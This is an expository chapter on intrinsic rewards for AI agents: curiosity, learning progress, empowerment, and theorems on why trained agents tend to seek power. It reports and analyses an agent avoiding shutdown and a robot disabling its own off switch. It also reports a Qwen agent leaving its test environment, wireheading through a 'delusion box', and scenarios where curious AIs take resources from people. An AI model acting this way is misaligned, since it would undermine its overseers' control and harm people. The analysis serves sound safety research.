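Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, went through several of these rewards himself. As Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, recounts, his 1990 system rewarded prediction error. In 1991 he replaced error with improvement, because noise would otherwise hold the agent's attention for ever. A 1995 version rewarded information gain, which measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs:

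information gain = Σ (new probability) × log₂(new probability / old probability)

The sum runs over the hypotheses the agent is considering. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that a switch works the hall light or does nothing. When it presses the switch and the light comes on, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 1. The gain is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, and pressing again gains nothing. Each new picture on the random television also carries 1 bit in the ordinary sense, because the robot could not have guessed it. But if the robot already knows that the pictures are random, its beliefs about how the television works don't change, so its information gain is zero.

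Schmidhuber's general version replaces prediction with compression. The agent stores its whole history and looks for shorter ways to encode it, and its reward is the number of bits each improvement saves. It gets no reward from a dark room, where there is nothing left to compress, or from white noise, which it can't compress. Patterns it can learn are rewarding only until it has learned them.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan applied learning progress to robots. In a system they published with Verena Hafner in 2007, a robot sorted its experience into regions and compared its recent average prediction error in each region with its earlier average. It then preferred activities in the regions where error was falling fastest. Using this method, a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat moved through a series of activities, leaving each one when its predictions stopped improving.

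For a long time, measuring learning progress took too much computation to use at scale. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that there was no computationally feasible way to do it, and much of the work that followed improved rewards for surprise instead. *BYOL-Explore* (2022), for example, used the same prediction error to train a world model and a curious policy, and outperformed both of the methods above on the ten Atari games where exploration is hardest.

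Measuring learning progress now takes less computation. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) use one network to predict the next observation and another to predict the error that the previous version of the first network would have made. The reward is the expected old error minus the actual new error, both on a logarithmic scale. The second network matters because noise makes individual errors vary, so subtracting one from another can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something.

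Their results are good where there is noise and less impressive elsewhere. On the MountainCar test, their agent covered 76.5% of the possible states in the clean version and 67.0% after they added an action that produced random observations. A competing method that rewards disagreement among several models fell from 91.2% to 61.0%. In a 3D maze, their agent visited the most states on average across one clean and two noisy versions, though another method visited slightly more in the clean one. Their agent also began scoring in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million.

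Hou and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that their reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero and otherwise at least proportional to it. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which is stronger than what they prove, because a lower bound doesn't guarantee that a larger reward means a larger gain.

Falling error is also an imperfect sign of learning. A network's error can stay flat for a long time, or rise, while its internal settings are changing in ways that improve its predictions later. An agent rewarded for falling error might give up on a subject just before mastering it. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) therefore proposes measuring progress by changes in the network's settings. (Schmidhuber's 1991 system was similar in that it learned to predict how much its own predictor would change.) The 2026 paper describes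 learning progress as an abstract target that all of these measures approximate.

Sutton now wants a reward of this kind. At the conference in July 2026, he told reporters that a baby tracks how much it is still learning from each problem and moves on when it gets bored. He said that an agent that could measure its own learning progress and turn it into an internal reward would be a transformative design (金, 2026, *对话强化学习之父萨顿*, in the Chinese news outlet Yicai). He also described a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, meant to produce robots sturdy enough for months of physical trial and error.

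If the agent uses this reward only to choose and practise subtasks, its main policy can still be optimized for the original reward alone. But the reward component he described to Patel would make learning part of the agent's final goal.

### Which of these rewards run out

The values in the piano's progress column add up to 0.75, which is the first error minus the last. However many times the robot visits the piano, the total can't exceed 0.80, the error it started with. The same holds for everything else in the flat, so the total reward a robot can get for learning progress is limited by how much there is to learn.

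Rewards for unfamiliarity also fade with repetition, although more slowly in some versions. A common bonus is 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, which falls to 0.01 by the ten-thousandth visit. Prediction error also fades if the agent can learn to predict everything around it, but a single source of noise is enough to sustain it indefinitely.

A reward for learning progress can continue even when little is left to learn. One way is to measure progress by the logarithm of the error, as Hou and colleagues do, so that halving a tiny error earns as much as halving a large one. In principle, the robot could keep earning reward forever by predicting the same piano more and more precisely. In their experiments, however, errors soon stopped falling, and in a simple test with images the reward fell to about zero within roughly 150 steps.

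The other is forgetting. If the robot's memory is limited and its reward doesn't fall when it loses knowledge, it can forget the piano, relearn it and collect the reward each time. An agent meant to keep learning for its whole life, with room for a limited number of features, would be vulnerable to this.

The size of the world matters more. When Hou and colleagues' agent had nearly exhausted the part of Montezuma's Revenge it knew, its curiosity reward faded, then shot up again once it entered a new area. In a flat, this can happen only as often as there are rooms, so a reward for learning progress limits itself. The same reward formula can keep producing reward indefinitely in a world with more to learn than any agent could get through, where every place the agent can't yet reach might hold something to learn.

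A small weight on curiosity doesn't remove the problem. In one set of tests, Burda and colleagues set β to 0.01. With that weight, learning everything about the piano is worth 0.008, so the robot would have to learn everything about 125 pianos to earn as much as it does for putting one toy in the box. It will still put the toys away, but once they are all in the box, the curiosity reward determines what it does for the rest of the day.

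### Problems that a language model sets itself

Language models can also write their own practice problems. *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, has one model both write problems and solve them. Each problem involves a short program, an input and an output, and the model must work out whichever of the three is missing. A computer runs the code to check the answer, so nobody needs to supply problems or solutions.

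The model gets a reward for solving a problem correctly. For posing one, its reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, except that a problem nobody solves earns nothing. If the model makes eight attempts, the rewards are:

- 0 if all eight succeed
- 0.5 if four succeed
- 0.875 if one succeeds
- 0 if none succeeds

The best problem is therefore one that the model can only just solve. As the model improves, it has to find harder problems, so this reward doesn't run out as long as the model can generate them.

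Difficulty is only a proxy for learning, though, and rewarding it can recreate the noisy television problem. If a program scrambles its input beyond what the model can follow and then returns yes or no, the model will guess right about half the time. The problem then earns a reward of around 0.5, even though the model learns nothing from it.

In practice the method worked well. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model for coding, training raised the average score on coding and mathematics tests by about 10 points. The result was slightly better than earlier models that had learned from tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. Larger starting models improved more. (All of them had already learned from human text, so "zero" refers only to the practice problems.)

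Zhao and colleagues saw what they called an "uh-oh moment" in one model, from Meta's Llama family. While composing a problem, the model wrote that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. This is weak evidence of a drive to dominate, because the model was being rewarded for problems that a solver fails most of the time, and people often talk about hard puzzles by boasting of outsmarting others. Nothing suggests that the model acted on the remark outside the exercise. The remark does show that a model writing its own tasks can also give them a purpose that nobody has reviewed.

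### Whose purpose curiosity serves

Schmidhuber argues for building curiosity into the reward because an agent with limited computing power would need too much computation to discover the value of exploring from scratch, especially when rewards are rare. He is responding to the objection that a good enough planner would work out for itself that exploring helps it find toys, and its curiosity would then remain instrumental. He acknowledges that his argument ignores cases in which curiosity does harm.

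Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto studied the same trade-off in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They distinguished between the reward an agent learns from and its fitness, which measures how well its whole life serves a designer's goals or evolutionary success. They then searched for the reward functions that produced the agents with the highest fitness.

In one experiment, an agent's fitness depended only on how much food it ate. The agent lived in a small grid with two boxes, and in one version the boxes held no food until the second half of its life. The best reward function still included a reward for opening boxes. Agents with that reward had learned to open boxes by the time the food arrived.

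The designer wanted agents to open boxes so that they would get fed, but the agent opens boxes as an end in itself. It will go on opening them even if the food is permanently removed, whereas the tidying robot would stop going to its dock if its battery never ran out. Evolution may have given animals curiosity in much the same way. A designer who adds a curiosity reward to save computation also gives the agent an extra final goal, which remains after it has stopped being useful.

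*Reward Function Design*, an essay on the rewards that might make advanced agents safe, mentions curiosity as a rare example of a reward that depends on more than visible behaviour. If two identical robots open the same door, only the one that didn't know what was behind it gets the reward.

### What a pure knowledge-seeker would want

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* describes an agent with no teacher, no task and therefore no task reward. Its only aim is to explore its whole world as well as possible. The agent is a theoretical ideal with unlimited computing power. It considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives each a probability, and chooses actions that it expects to rule out as many programs as possible.

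Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* compares such an agent with three others by giving each a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. A reward-maximising agent would use the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will use the box once its confidence that the box works exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 67% for r = 0.5. Agents that seek a fixed goal or correct predictions would also use the box.

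The knowledge-seeker has no lasting use for inputs it writes itself, because they rule out nothing about the outside world. It therefore goes back to observing the world. Many people would count this in its favour, since cheating on the reward is a common worry about reward maximisers, but it also means that the agent never loses interest in its surroundings.

Noise can still mislead a knowledge-seeking agent, depending on how the designer defines knowledge. Ring and Orseau's agent looks for the inputs it finds hardest to predict. That works in a deterministic world, but as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains, noise distracts such an agent from finding out which world it is in. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter fixed this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) by rewarding information gain. They proved that their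 agent doesn't treat noise as information and avoids traps it could never escape.

That last result gives the agent a reason to survive, because being switched off for good is a trap for an agent that seeks only to learn. Ring and Orseau reached a similar conclusion when they let the environment alter the agents' code. The reward maximiser with a delusion box came to behave like an agent whose only aim is survival, while the knowledge-seeker kept exploring but became, in their word, more "timorous".

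The rest of the argument is informal but short. An agent that seeks to rule out hypotheses has reason to run experiments, starting with the easy ones. Later experiments require instruments, which require materials and energy, and interpreting the results requires computing power. If the world is large enough, there is always another experiment to run. A pure knowledge-seeker is therefore one of the clearer cases of an agent that would benefit from acquiring resources, with no obvious stopping point.

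This still depends on what the agent can do. A knowledge-seeker confined to a flat would take the piano apart, but it couldn't build a telescope. And its interest in resources is instrumental, so it would have no reason to hold on to anything that had nothing more to teach it and couldn't help it learn something else. (Agents rewarded directly for having control, the subject of the next section, are different in this respect.)

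### Would a maximally curious AI keep people around?

When Elon Musk launched his company xAI in July 2023, he proposed making AI safe by building one that was "maximally curious" and tried to understand the universe. He expected such an AI to be on humanity's side because, he argued, a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without, much as Earth is more interesting than Mars.

Scott Alexander replied within days in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He observed that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this usually ends badly for the flies. He argued that a curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. Or it might dissect a few thousand people and run simulations from then on. Eventually it would know enough about people and want to study something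 else, and it might then find the Earth more useful as a particle accelerator.

Alexander also doubted that anyone could instil the right kind of curiosity. Training can reward an AI for acting curious, but many different goals would produce the same behaviour. His examples include an AI that wants to know where every atom in the solar system is, which is easiest when the solar system is empty, and one that prefers random noise to people because noise is more complex. The essay *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* likewise argues that maximal curiosity is about as hard to achieve as good values and would not lead to a good outcome anyway.

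These objections apply to different rewards. The AI that prefers noise is maximising surprise, and a reward for learning progress would remove that preference. The AI that empties the solar system is maximising how much it knows as a share of what there is to know. A reward for new learning would give it a reason not to empty the solar system, since there would be little left to learn in an empty one.

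The agent's boredom is harder to get around, because its loss of interest in what it has already learned is what makes the learning-progress reward immune to noise. Musk's best reply would be that people, unlike the piano, keep inventing things, so there may always be something new to learn from them, and an agent that destroyed them could never get that back. A patient knowledge-seeker would take this into account. But it would compare what people could still teach it with what it could learn by using their land and energy in some other way, and the reward doesn't guarantee that people would be the better source. Even if they were, the agent would have a reason to keep them alive and under observation, but no reason to care whether they were free or happy.

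Schmidhuber is more optimistic. He has said in interviews over the past decade or so that curious AIs will be fascinated by life and by their origins in human civilisation, at least until they fully understand them. He expects most of them to leave after that, because nearly all the matter and energy in the solar system is away from Earth and robots are better suited to space than people are. He thinks they will spread through the solar system and then the galaxy, and will mostly be interested in one another.

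In his forecast, curious machines would seek resources on an enormous scale, but people would be safe because most of those resources are far from Earth. That is some comfort, because an agent that can easily use the asteroid belt has less need of anyone's farmland. But the machines would start out on Earth, where the first factories, power stations and launch sites would have to be, and they would compete with people for resources there before they could reach any others. An agent that wants as many resources as possible would also still have a reason to take those on Earth, even if most are elsewhere.

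## Rewards for having control

A curious agent has a use for keys and energy only while they help it discover something. A designer can also reward an agent for control itself. The best-known measure for this is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. They had animals in mind as well as robots. Natural selection gives an animal very little feedback on any single move, so an inner signal that favours being well prepared could help it. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people prefer to own even when they have no bottle to open.

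### Control in bits

Empowerment is the channel capacity between a sequence of actions and what the agent observes afterwards. Channel capacity comes from communication theory, where it is the most information that a sender can reliably get through a line. Here the actions are the message, the world is the line and the agent's sensors are the receiver:

empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

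A is a sequence of n actions and S is the observation that follows. H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about that observation, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the actions. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it does.

Random events don't count as control. Suppose the random television has two buttons, and either one turns the screen black or white with equal probability. The picture has 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing which button the robot pressed doesn't reduce it, so the choice of button gives the robot 1 − 1 = 0 bits of control over the picture.

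In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, so H(S | A) is zero. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Suppose the tidying robot can move one cell north, east, south or west on a grid, or stay put. There are 25 possible two-step sequences, but many end in the same cell. From an open cell, the robot can reach 13 cells: its own, four that are one step away and eight that are two steps away.

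| Robot's situation | States within two steps | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 13 | 3.70 |
| Corner | 6 | 2.58 |
| Against a wall, beside a locked door | 9 | 3.17 |
| Same place, with the key | 11 | 3.46 |
| Open floor, with a remote control for a lamp | 18 | 4.17 |
| Open floor, battery good for one step | 5 | 2.32 |
| Open floor, battery flat | 1 | 0 |

With the key, the robot can also reach the doorway and the first cell beyond it. The remote control adds a sixth action, which switches the lamp on or off. The robot can now finish in any of the 13 cells with the lamp off, or in any of five cells with the lamp on.

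Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, so an agent that maximises empowerment has a built-in reason to avoid it.

### Control as a final goal

Suppose the robot has a key to a cupboard that it knows is empty. The key is useless to a robot rewarded only for toys, or to one rewarded for learning. A robot rewarded for empowerment keeps the key, because being able to enter the cupboard adds to its reward even if it never goes in. It might collect every key in the flat and then stand still in the spot from which it can reach the most places.

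Omohundro and Bostrom argued that control would be useful to an agent pursuing some other goal. That argument isn't needed here, because the reward measures control itself. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) says that training an assistant to empower itself would create a general power-seeking agent.

How much control such an agent would seek depends on its world and on how many steps ahead it looks. Each extra bit of reward requires twice as many reachable states, so returns diminish. The formula sets no upper limit on the reward, but a small world does. In the first maze that Klyubin and his co-authors tested, which had 100 cells, an agent could reach between 11 and 46 cells in five steps, depending on where it started. With 100 steps it could reach every cell from anywhere, so every position earned the same reward and the agent had no reason to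 move. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". However, an agent that could add new sensors and motors to itself could raise the limit.

Short horizons have the opposite effect. With a two-step horizon, the key is worth nothing to a robot standing three cells from the door. Money or a power station would also be worth nothing to it, since they bring benefits only after thousands of steps.

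Empowerment quickly becomes impractical to compute exactly as the horizon grows. With five actions, there are 25 possible sequences over two steps, nearly 10 million over ten and about 95 trillion over twenty. Many researchers therefore estimate "effective" empowerment, which drops the maximum and measures how much information the actions an agent actually takes carry about what follows. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) points out that effective empowerment can be far below the control the agent could achieve.

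### Control over sensors and control over people

Empowerment covers only the effects that an agent can perceive. Klyubin and his co-authors showed this with a box in the middle of a grid. Empowerment was higher near the box when the agent could both push it and see it, but the box made no difference when the agent could push it without seeing it. A designer can therefore choose what the agent tries to control by limiting what it perceives. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" that picks out the relevant parts of the world.

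It also means that an agent can have a lot of empowerment but very little power. A television remote with 100 working channel buttons offers log₂(100) = 6.6 bits in a single press, while one step across the floor offers 2.3. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent could get stuck on a toy like this. Similarly, if a device inside the robot's camera showed a different picture for each of its 25 two-step sequences, the robot would get log₂(25) = 4.6 bits, the most that five actions can produce in two steps, without changing anything in the flat.

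People matter to such an agent only through their effect on what it observes. A lamp with four settings and a person who obeys four commands are each worth 2 bits of empowerment. The reward therefore gives the agent no special reason to dominate people, and no reason not to. People who move things around unpredictably lower the agent's empowerment by making the results of its actions less certain. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* notes that empowerment can stay high if the others are regular or submissive. An agent that took this into account would have a reason to make people predictable or keep them out of the way.

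Agents that seek empowerment need not conflict, though. Salge and colleagues describe some shared worlds where one agent can gain empowerment only by reducing another's, and others where all the agents end up with plenty by each pursuing only their own.

### Skills that can be told apart

Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues used a related quantity in *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018) to let agents learn skills without any task. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a skill number z at random and acts on it throughout. A second network looks at the states the agent visits and guesses the number. In bits, the agent's reward is

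reward = log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z)

where q is the probability that the second network gives to the correct skill and p is the probability of drawing it. With eight equally likely skills, the agent earns 3 bits when the network is certain and right, 2 bits when it gives the right skill a probability of one half, and nothing when it can only guess. Simulated robots trained this way learned to run, jump and do flips without being rewarded for any of them.

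*Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes this as an empowerment method. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) says more carefully that such skills can help to estimate empowerment but don't maximise it. If an observer can reliably tell from the result which of eight skills the agent used, the agent has at least 3 bits of control. But the tidying robot could earn all 3 bits by parking in eight different spots in the hall, so finding a key would add nothing to its reward. Distinguishable skills are evidence of some control, but when the number of skills is fixed, the reward gives the agent little reason to seek more.

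### Measuring the control of language-model agents

Empowerment can also be measured in agents that aren't rewarded for it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents a method for agents that act through text, such as those that browse websites. The method scores how well a later observation fits the current one, then averages how much that score changes when the agent's action is included. A trained text encoder gives similar codes to different descriptions of the same situation so that they aren't treated as different states.

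In small text games, where the researchers could also calculate effective empowerment directly, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. On simulated websites, agents with higher estimated empowerment generally earned more task reward in three of four areas, but the correlation across all four was only 0.39. In a customer-service test, small models invented tool calls that didn't work, and the method counted the resulting variety of error messages as control.

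A model from the Qwen family also scored high on the simulated Reddit site while failing its tasks. It had left the test environment for outside websites in 41% of its runs. Song and colleagues treat the high score as a case where the measure failed to track ability, but the measure seems useful for detecting agents that go where they shouldn't.

They also had agents log in to a shop's administration page. GPT-4o found the password and logged in on 137 of 182 runs. The agent had been told where to find the password and needed to log in to do its job, so this was not evidence of a desire for power. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 when it typed invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the estimate.) This suggests that the measure can detect when an agent gains access to something important.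 Song and colleagues acknowledge that it misses indirect influence over what others believe and decide, which may be the easiest route to power for a system that works through conversation.

### Rewarding an agent for someone else's control

Salge and Polani proposed in 2017 that robots should protect and increase people's empowerment, as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The attraction is that the robot doesn't have to know what a person wants, because things like an open door and a clear floor are useful for many purposes.

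In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) compared assistants that try to increase a person's empowerment with assistants that guess the person's goal. The first kind worked better in some cases because the goal was ambiguous or the guess was wrong. Empowerment was too slow to compute, so they used a faster stand-in based on how widely the outcomes of random actions spread. They tested it with people steering a simulated vehicle.

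Four years later, Vivek Myers and colleagues gave the idea some theoretical support in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). They proved that, under certain assumptions and with a long enough horizon, a person's effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the person's average reward across many possible goals. Because the bound is on an average, it doesn't guarantee any reward to a person with an unusual goal.

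Ellis and colleagues applied the approach to programming assistants. They trained a language model to complete a programmer's text only as far as the next words were predictable, leaving the real decisions to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to one without this training whose suggestions were capped at 20 tokens (short pieces of text). Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from it.

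This is good evidence for assistants that stop at the right point, but weaker evidence for empowerment as an objective. Training measured only predictability, which is linked to empowerment through a rough upper bound. The preferred assistant's suggestions were also about half as long, which may explain part of the difference.

A more basic objection is that having many options isn't the same as being able to get what you want. Suppose an assistant can give a disabled person either a light with 1,024 colours, worth 10 bits, or four buttons that open the door, warm a meal, close the blinds and call a nurse, worth 2 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment installs the light. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that this kind of mistake can be arbitrarily large. Swapping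 the wires so that every button does the wrong thing wouldn't change the 2 bits either. (In skill discovery such a swap is harmless, since it doesn't matter which skill is number three.)

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, therefore count goals instead of outcomes:

human power = log₂ Σ (probability that the person reaches goal g if they pursue it)²

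The sum runs over the goals a person might have, much as Alexander Turner's measure of power averages over many possible goals. Four buttons that always work give log₂(4) = 2 bits, and four that work half the time give log₂(4 × ¼) = 0. This solves the problem of the faulty wiring, but it solves the problem of the light only if the list of goals is sensible. If the list includes all 1,024 colours, the light again scores higher.

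In a small simulation, a person stood behind a locked door, and a robot was rewarded only for the person's power. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, even though it didn't know where the person wanted to go.

### Whose control counts

That robot had only one person to consider. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed an assistant with a user and a bystander on 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

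| What the assistant can do | Trained for user's empowerment | Trained for user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stayed on the spot the bystander was trying to reach, or left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did not help the user. The assistants that inferred goals often froze the bystander, probably to keep them out of the user's way. The other assistants had less reason to do this, because they calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander would move at random. More capable assistants did not always do more harm.

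Yang and colleagues then rewarded an assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost empowerment, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user received less reward as a result. Nobody has a principled way to decide how much weight each person's empowerment should get.

Heitzig and Potham give the most weight to whoever has the least power. In their formula, no gain for one other person can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options. They acknowledge that a designer would still have to decide who counts as human.

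Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also worked out what their robot would do about its own off switch. In a simplified model, they prove that for most settings it would leave a pause button working but disable a button that destroys it, because a destroyed robot can never help anyone again. It would disable the pause button too if people were likely to press it often or relied heavily on the robot's help. They add that the robot might gain more power than the people it serves, for example through research whose results only it can use. The robot's reward counts only human power, so it would protect itself as a means to its goal, which is the reason Omohundro gave.

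## Why self-set subgoals might favour resources and control

An agent with an empowerment reward seeks control because its designers built that goal into the reward. Omohundro and Bostrom made the stronger claim that agents with ordinary rewards would seek control too. They supported it with examples, which a sceptic can answer with counterexamples. Several researchers have since tried to prove a version of the claim.

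### Counting the goals that favour open options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it in a state s, they consider many random reward functions, work out how much reward a perfect agent could collect from s under each one, and take the average:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

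V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent could get starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front turns this long-run total into an amount per step.

Suppose the tidying robot stands at a fork. One way leads to a landing with three rooms off it, and the other leads into a cupboard. Every door locks behind the robot, so it will end up in one of the three rooms or the cupboard for good. Each of the four places gives a fixed reward between 0 and 1 per step, with every value equally likely.

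In the cupboard, the robot gets an average reward of 1/2 per step, so the cupboard has a POWER of 0.5. From the landing, it can pick the best of three rooms, and the highest of three such rewards averages 3/4, so the landing has a POWER of 0.75.

Which way the robot should go depends on the rewards. Suppose the cupboard gives a reward of 0.9 and the rooms give 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. A robot that maximises long-run reward chooses the cupboard. But if we swap the cupboard's reward with that of any of the three rooms, the robot should choose the landing instead. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four places. The cupboard has the highest reward in 6 of them, and a room does in the other 18. The ratio is the same for any four different numbers.

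Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind. Roughly, if the possibilities that follow one action include a relabelled copy of those that follow another, then at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function favour the action with more possibilities (leaving out ties). Under most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward does best to avoid a state it can never leave. Researchers usually model being switched off as such a state. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour avoiding immediate death, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

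An option with more POWER can still be less likely to be the best choice. In an example from Turner and colleagues, a detour leads to a state from which the agent can reach three outcomes, while a direct route leads to a state that offers only two of them. The detour has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but the direct route is best two times out of three, because the extra outcome is the most rewarding only a third of the time.

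The theorems apply to perfect agents in finite worlds that they can observe completely. They also deal more with staying switched on than with gaining resources. From these results, Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

### From perfect planners to trained agents

Real agents don't plan perfectly, but the counting argument doesn't require them to. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the argument needs only an agent that people can redirect by changing some setting, such as its reward function. If every setting that sends the robot into the cupboard has three counterparts of its own that send it to the landing, then at least three times as many settings lead to the landing as to the cupboard. This holds whether the robot gets there by planning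 or by trial and error.

A weak agent can fail this condition. DQN, an Atari algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, whatever the rewards for keys and swords. An algorithm that can explore the next few rooms will get a sword if the reward for it is higher than the reward for the key in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms are easier to redirect, and that the tendency to seek power therefore grows with ability. OaK is an attempt to build an algorithm that is better in this way.

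Whether most reward functions favour survival, however, depends on whether the rewards attach to moves or to final outcomes. The agent in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves. If every move except "down" were fatal, most reward functions over moves would favour one of the four fatal moves, while most reward functions over final outcomes would favour going down and surviving. Turner and Tadepalli think that agents rewarded for final outcomes are more useful in practice. This is plausible, but it is an assumption about how people will build agents.

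Training also shapes an agent's goals, so they are not random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore consider only the goals consistent with training, which are the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit what the agent did.

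Training doesn't constrain the rewards for places the agent never visited, so we can swap those rewards freely. Suppose the agent arrives somewhere new, where it can either shut down for good or move among n places it can keep returning to. Each compatible goal that favours shutdown then has n counterparts that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour staying on (again leaving out ties). With nine such places, that is at least 90%.

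The theorem covers only agents that care enough about the future. For a place to count, the agent's expected visits to it, after discounting, must add up to more than 1. Take a place that the robot first reaches on its tenth step and can revisit every ten steps after that. The discounted visits add up to 0.59 if the discount factor is 0.9 and to 1.57 if it is 0.95, so the place counts only with the higher factor.

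Krakovna and Kramar list other assumptions, including that the agent has a goal at all and that it can't return from the new place to anywhere it knows. The most doubtful assumption is that every compatible goal is equally likely. Learning methods favour some solutions over others that fit the data just as well, and nobody knows whether they favour goals that involve staying switched on.

Unlike the agent in the theorem, an OaK agent also never stops training. If it has picked up a mistaken goal, it will keep receiving rewards that could correct the mistake. This helps with most errors, but less with one that leads the agent to disable its off switch.

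### Which features STOMP would select

These theorems are about an agent's main goal and don't mention subtasks. Sutton and colleagues don't discuss whether agents would seek resources. What follows is therefore an inference from their rule for choosing features, not a published result.

Under the rule, a feature merits a subtask if its contribution to the agent's value estimate is sometimes high and sometimes low. In this example, the robot now does a wider range of household jobs and can use the family's bank account. The invented numbers below show how the contributions might change from day to day.

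| Feature | Tidying day | Shopping day | Repair day | Quiet day | Subtask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Money in the account | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | Yes |
| Key to the garage | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | Yes |
| Screwdriver in the gripper | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | Yes |
| Toy held over the toy box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Hall lamp on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Energy, money, access and tools all qualify for subtasks, because they are worth a lot when a job needs them and little when no job does. An agent that follows the rule would probably practise acquiring them. Survival is an exception, because the robot computes its features only while it is switched on. A feature for "switched on" would never vary in its experience and so would not get a subtask, though a feature such as "someone is reaching for the switch" could.

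The rule also covers many things that aren't resources, such as a dry floor, which matters on mopping day and hardly at all on other days. If OaK ends up favouring resources, it will be because it keeps only the subtasks that prove useful in planning. In the table, the screwdriver helps on one day in four and the battery helps every day, so a skill for charging is more likely to be kept.

This is close to Bostrom's thesis, but applied to the changing tasks of a single agent instead of the goals of many agents. It is only a tendency, because the agent needs a feature that tracks the resource, some way to influence it, and enough past reward to have learned that the resource matters. For example, a robot without access to a bank account can't practise earning money.

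Practice also gives the agent more power in roughly Turner's sense, even before it acquires anything. POWER as defined above assumes a perfect agent. Some sequence of actions would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version that counts only what the agent knows how to do. In their example, with five possible final states and rewards between 0 and 1 as before, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that has learned to reach three of the states scores 3/4, and one that can reach all five scores 5/6. A robot that learns to open doors becomes more powerful in the same way, although the flat hasn't changed.

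### Whether a practised skill is a drive

An agent that has learned how to gain resources or control doesn't necessarily have a drive to seek them, just as someone who has learned to pick locks doesn't necessarily feel an urge to enter other people's houses. We would call it a drive, in the sense that would be alarming here, only if the agent kept acquiring resources or control whether or not it had any use for them.

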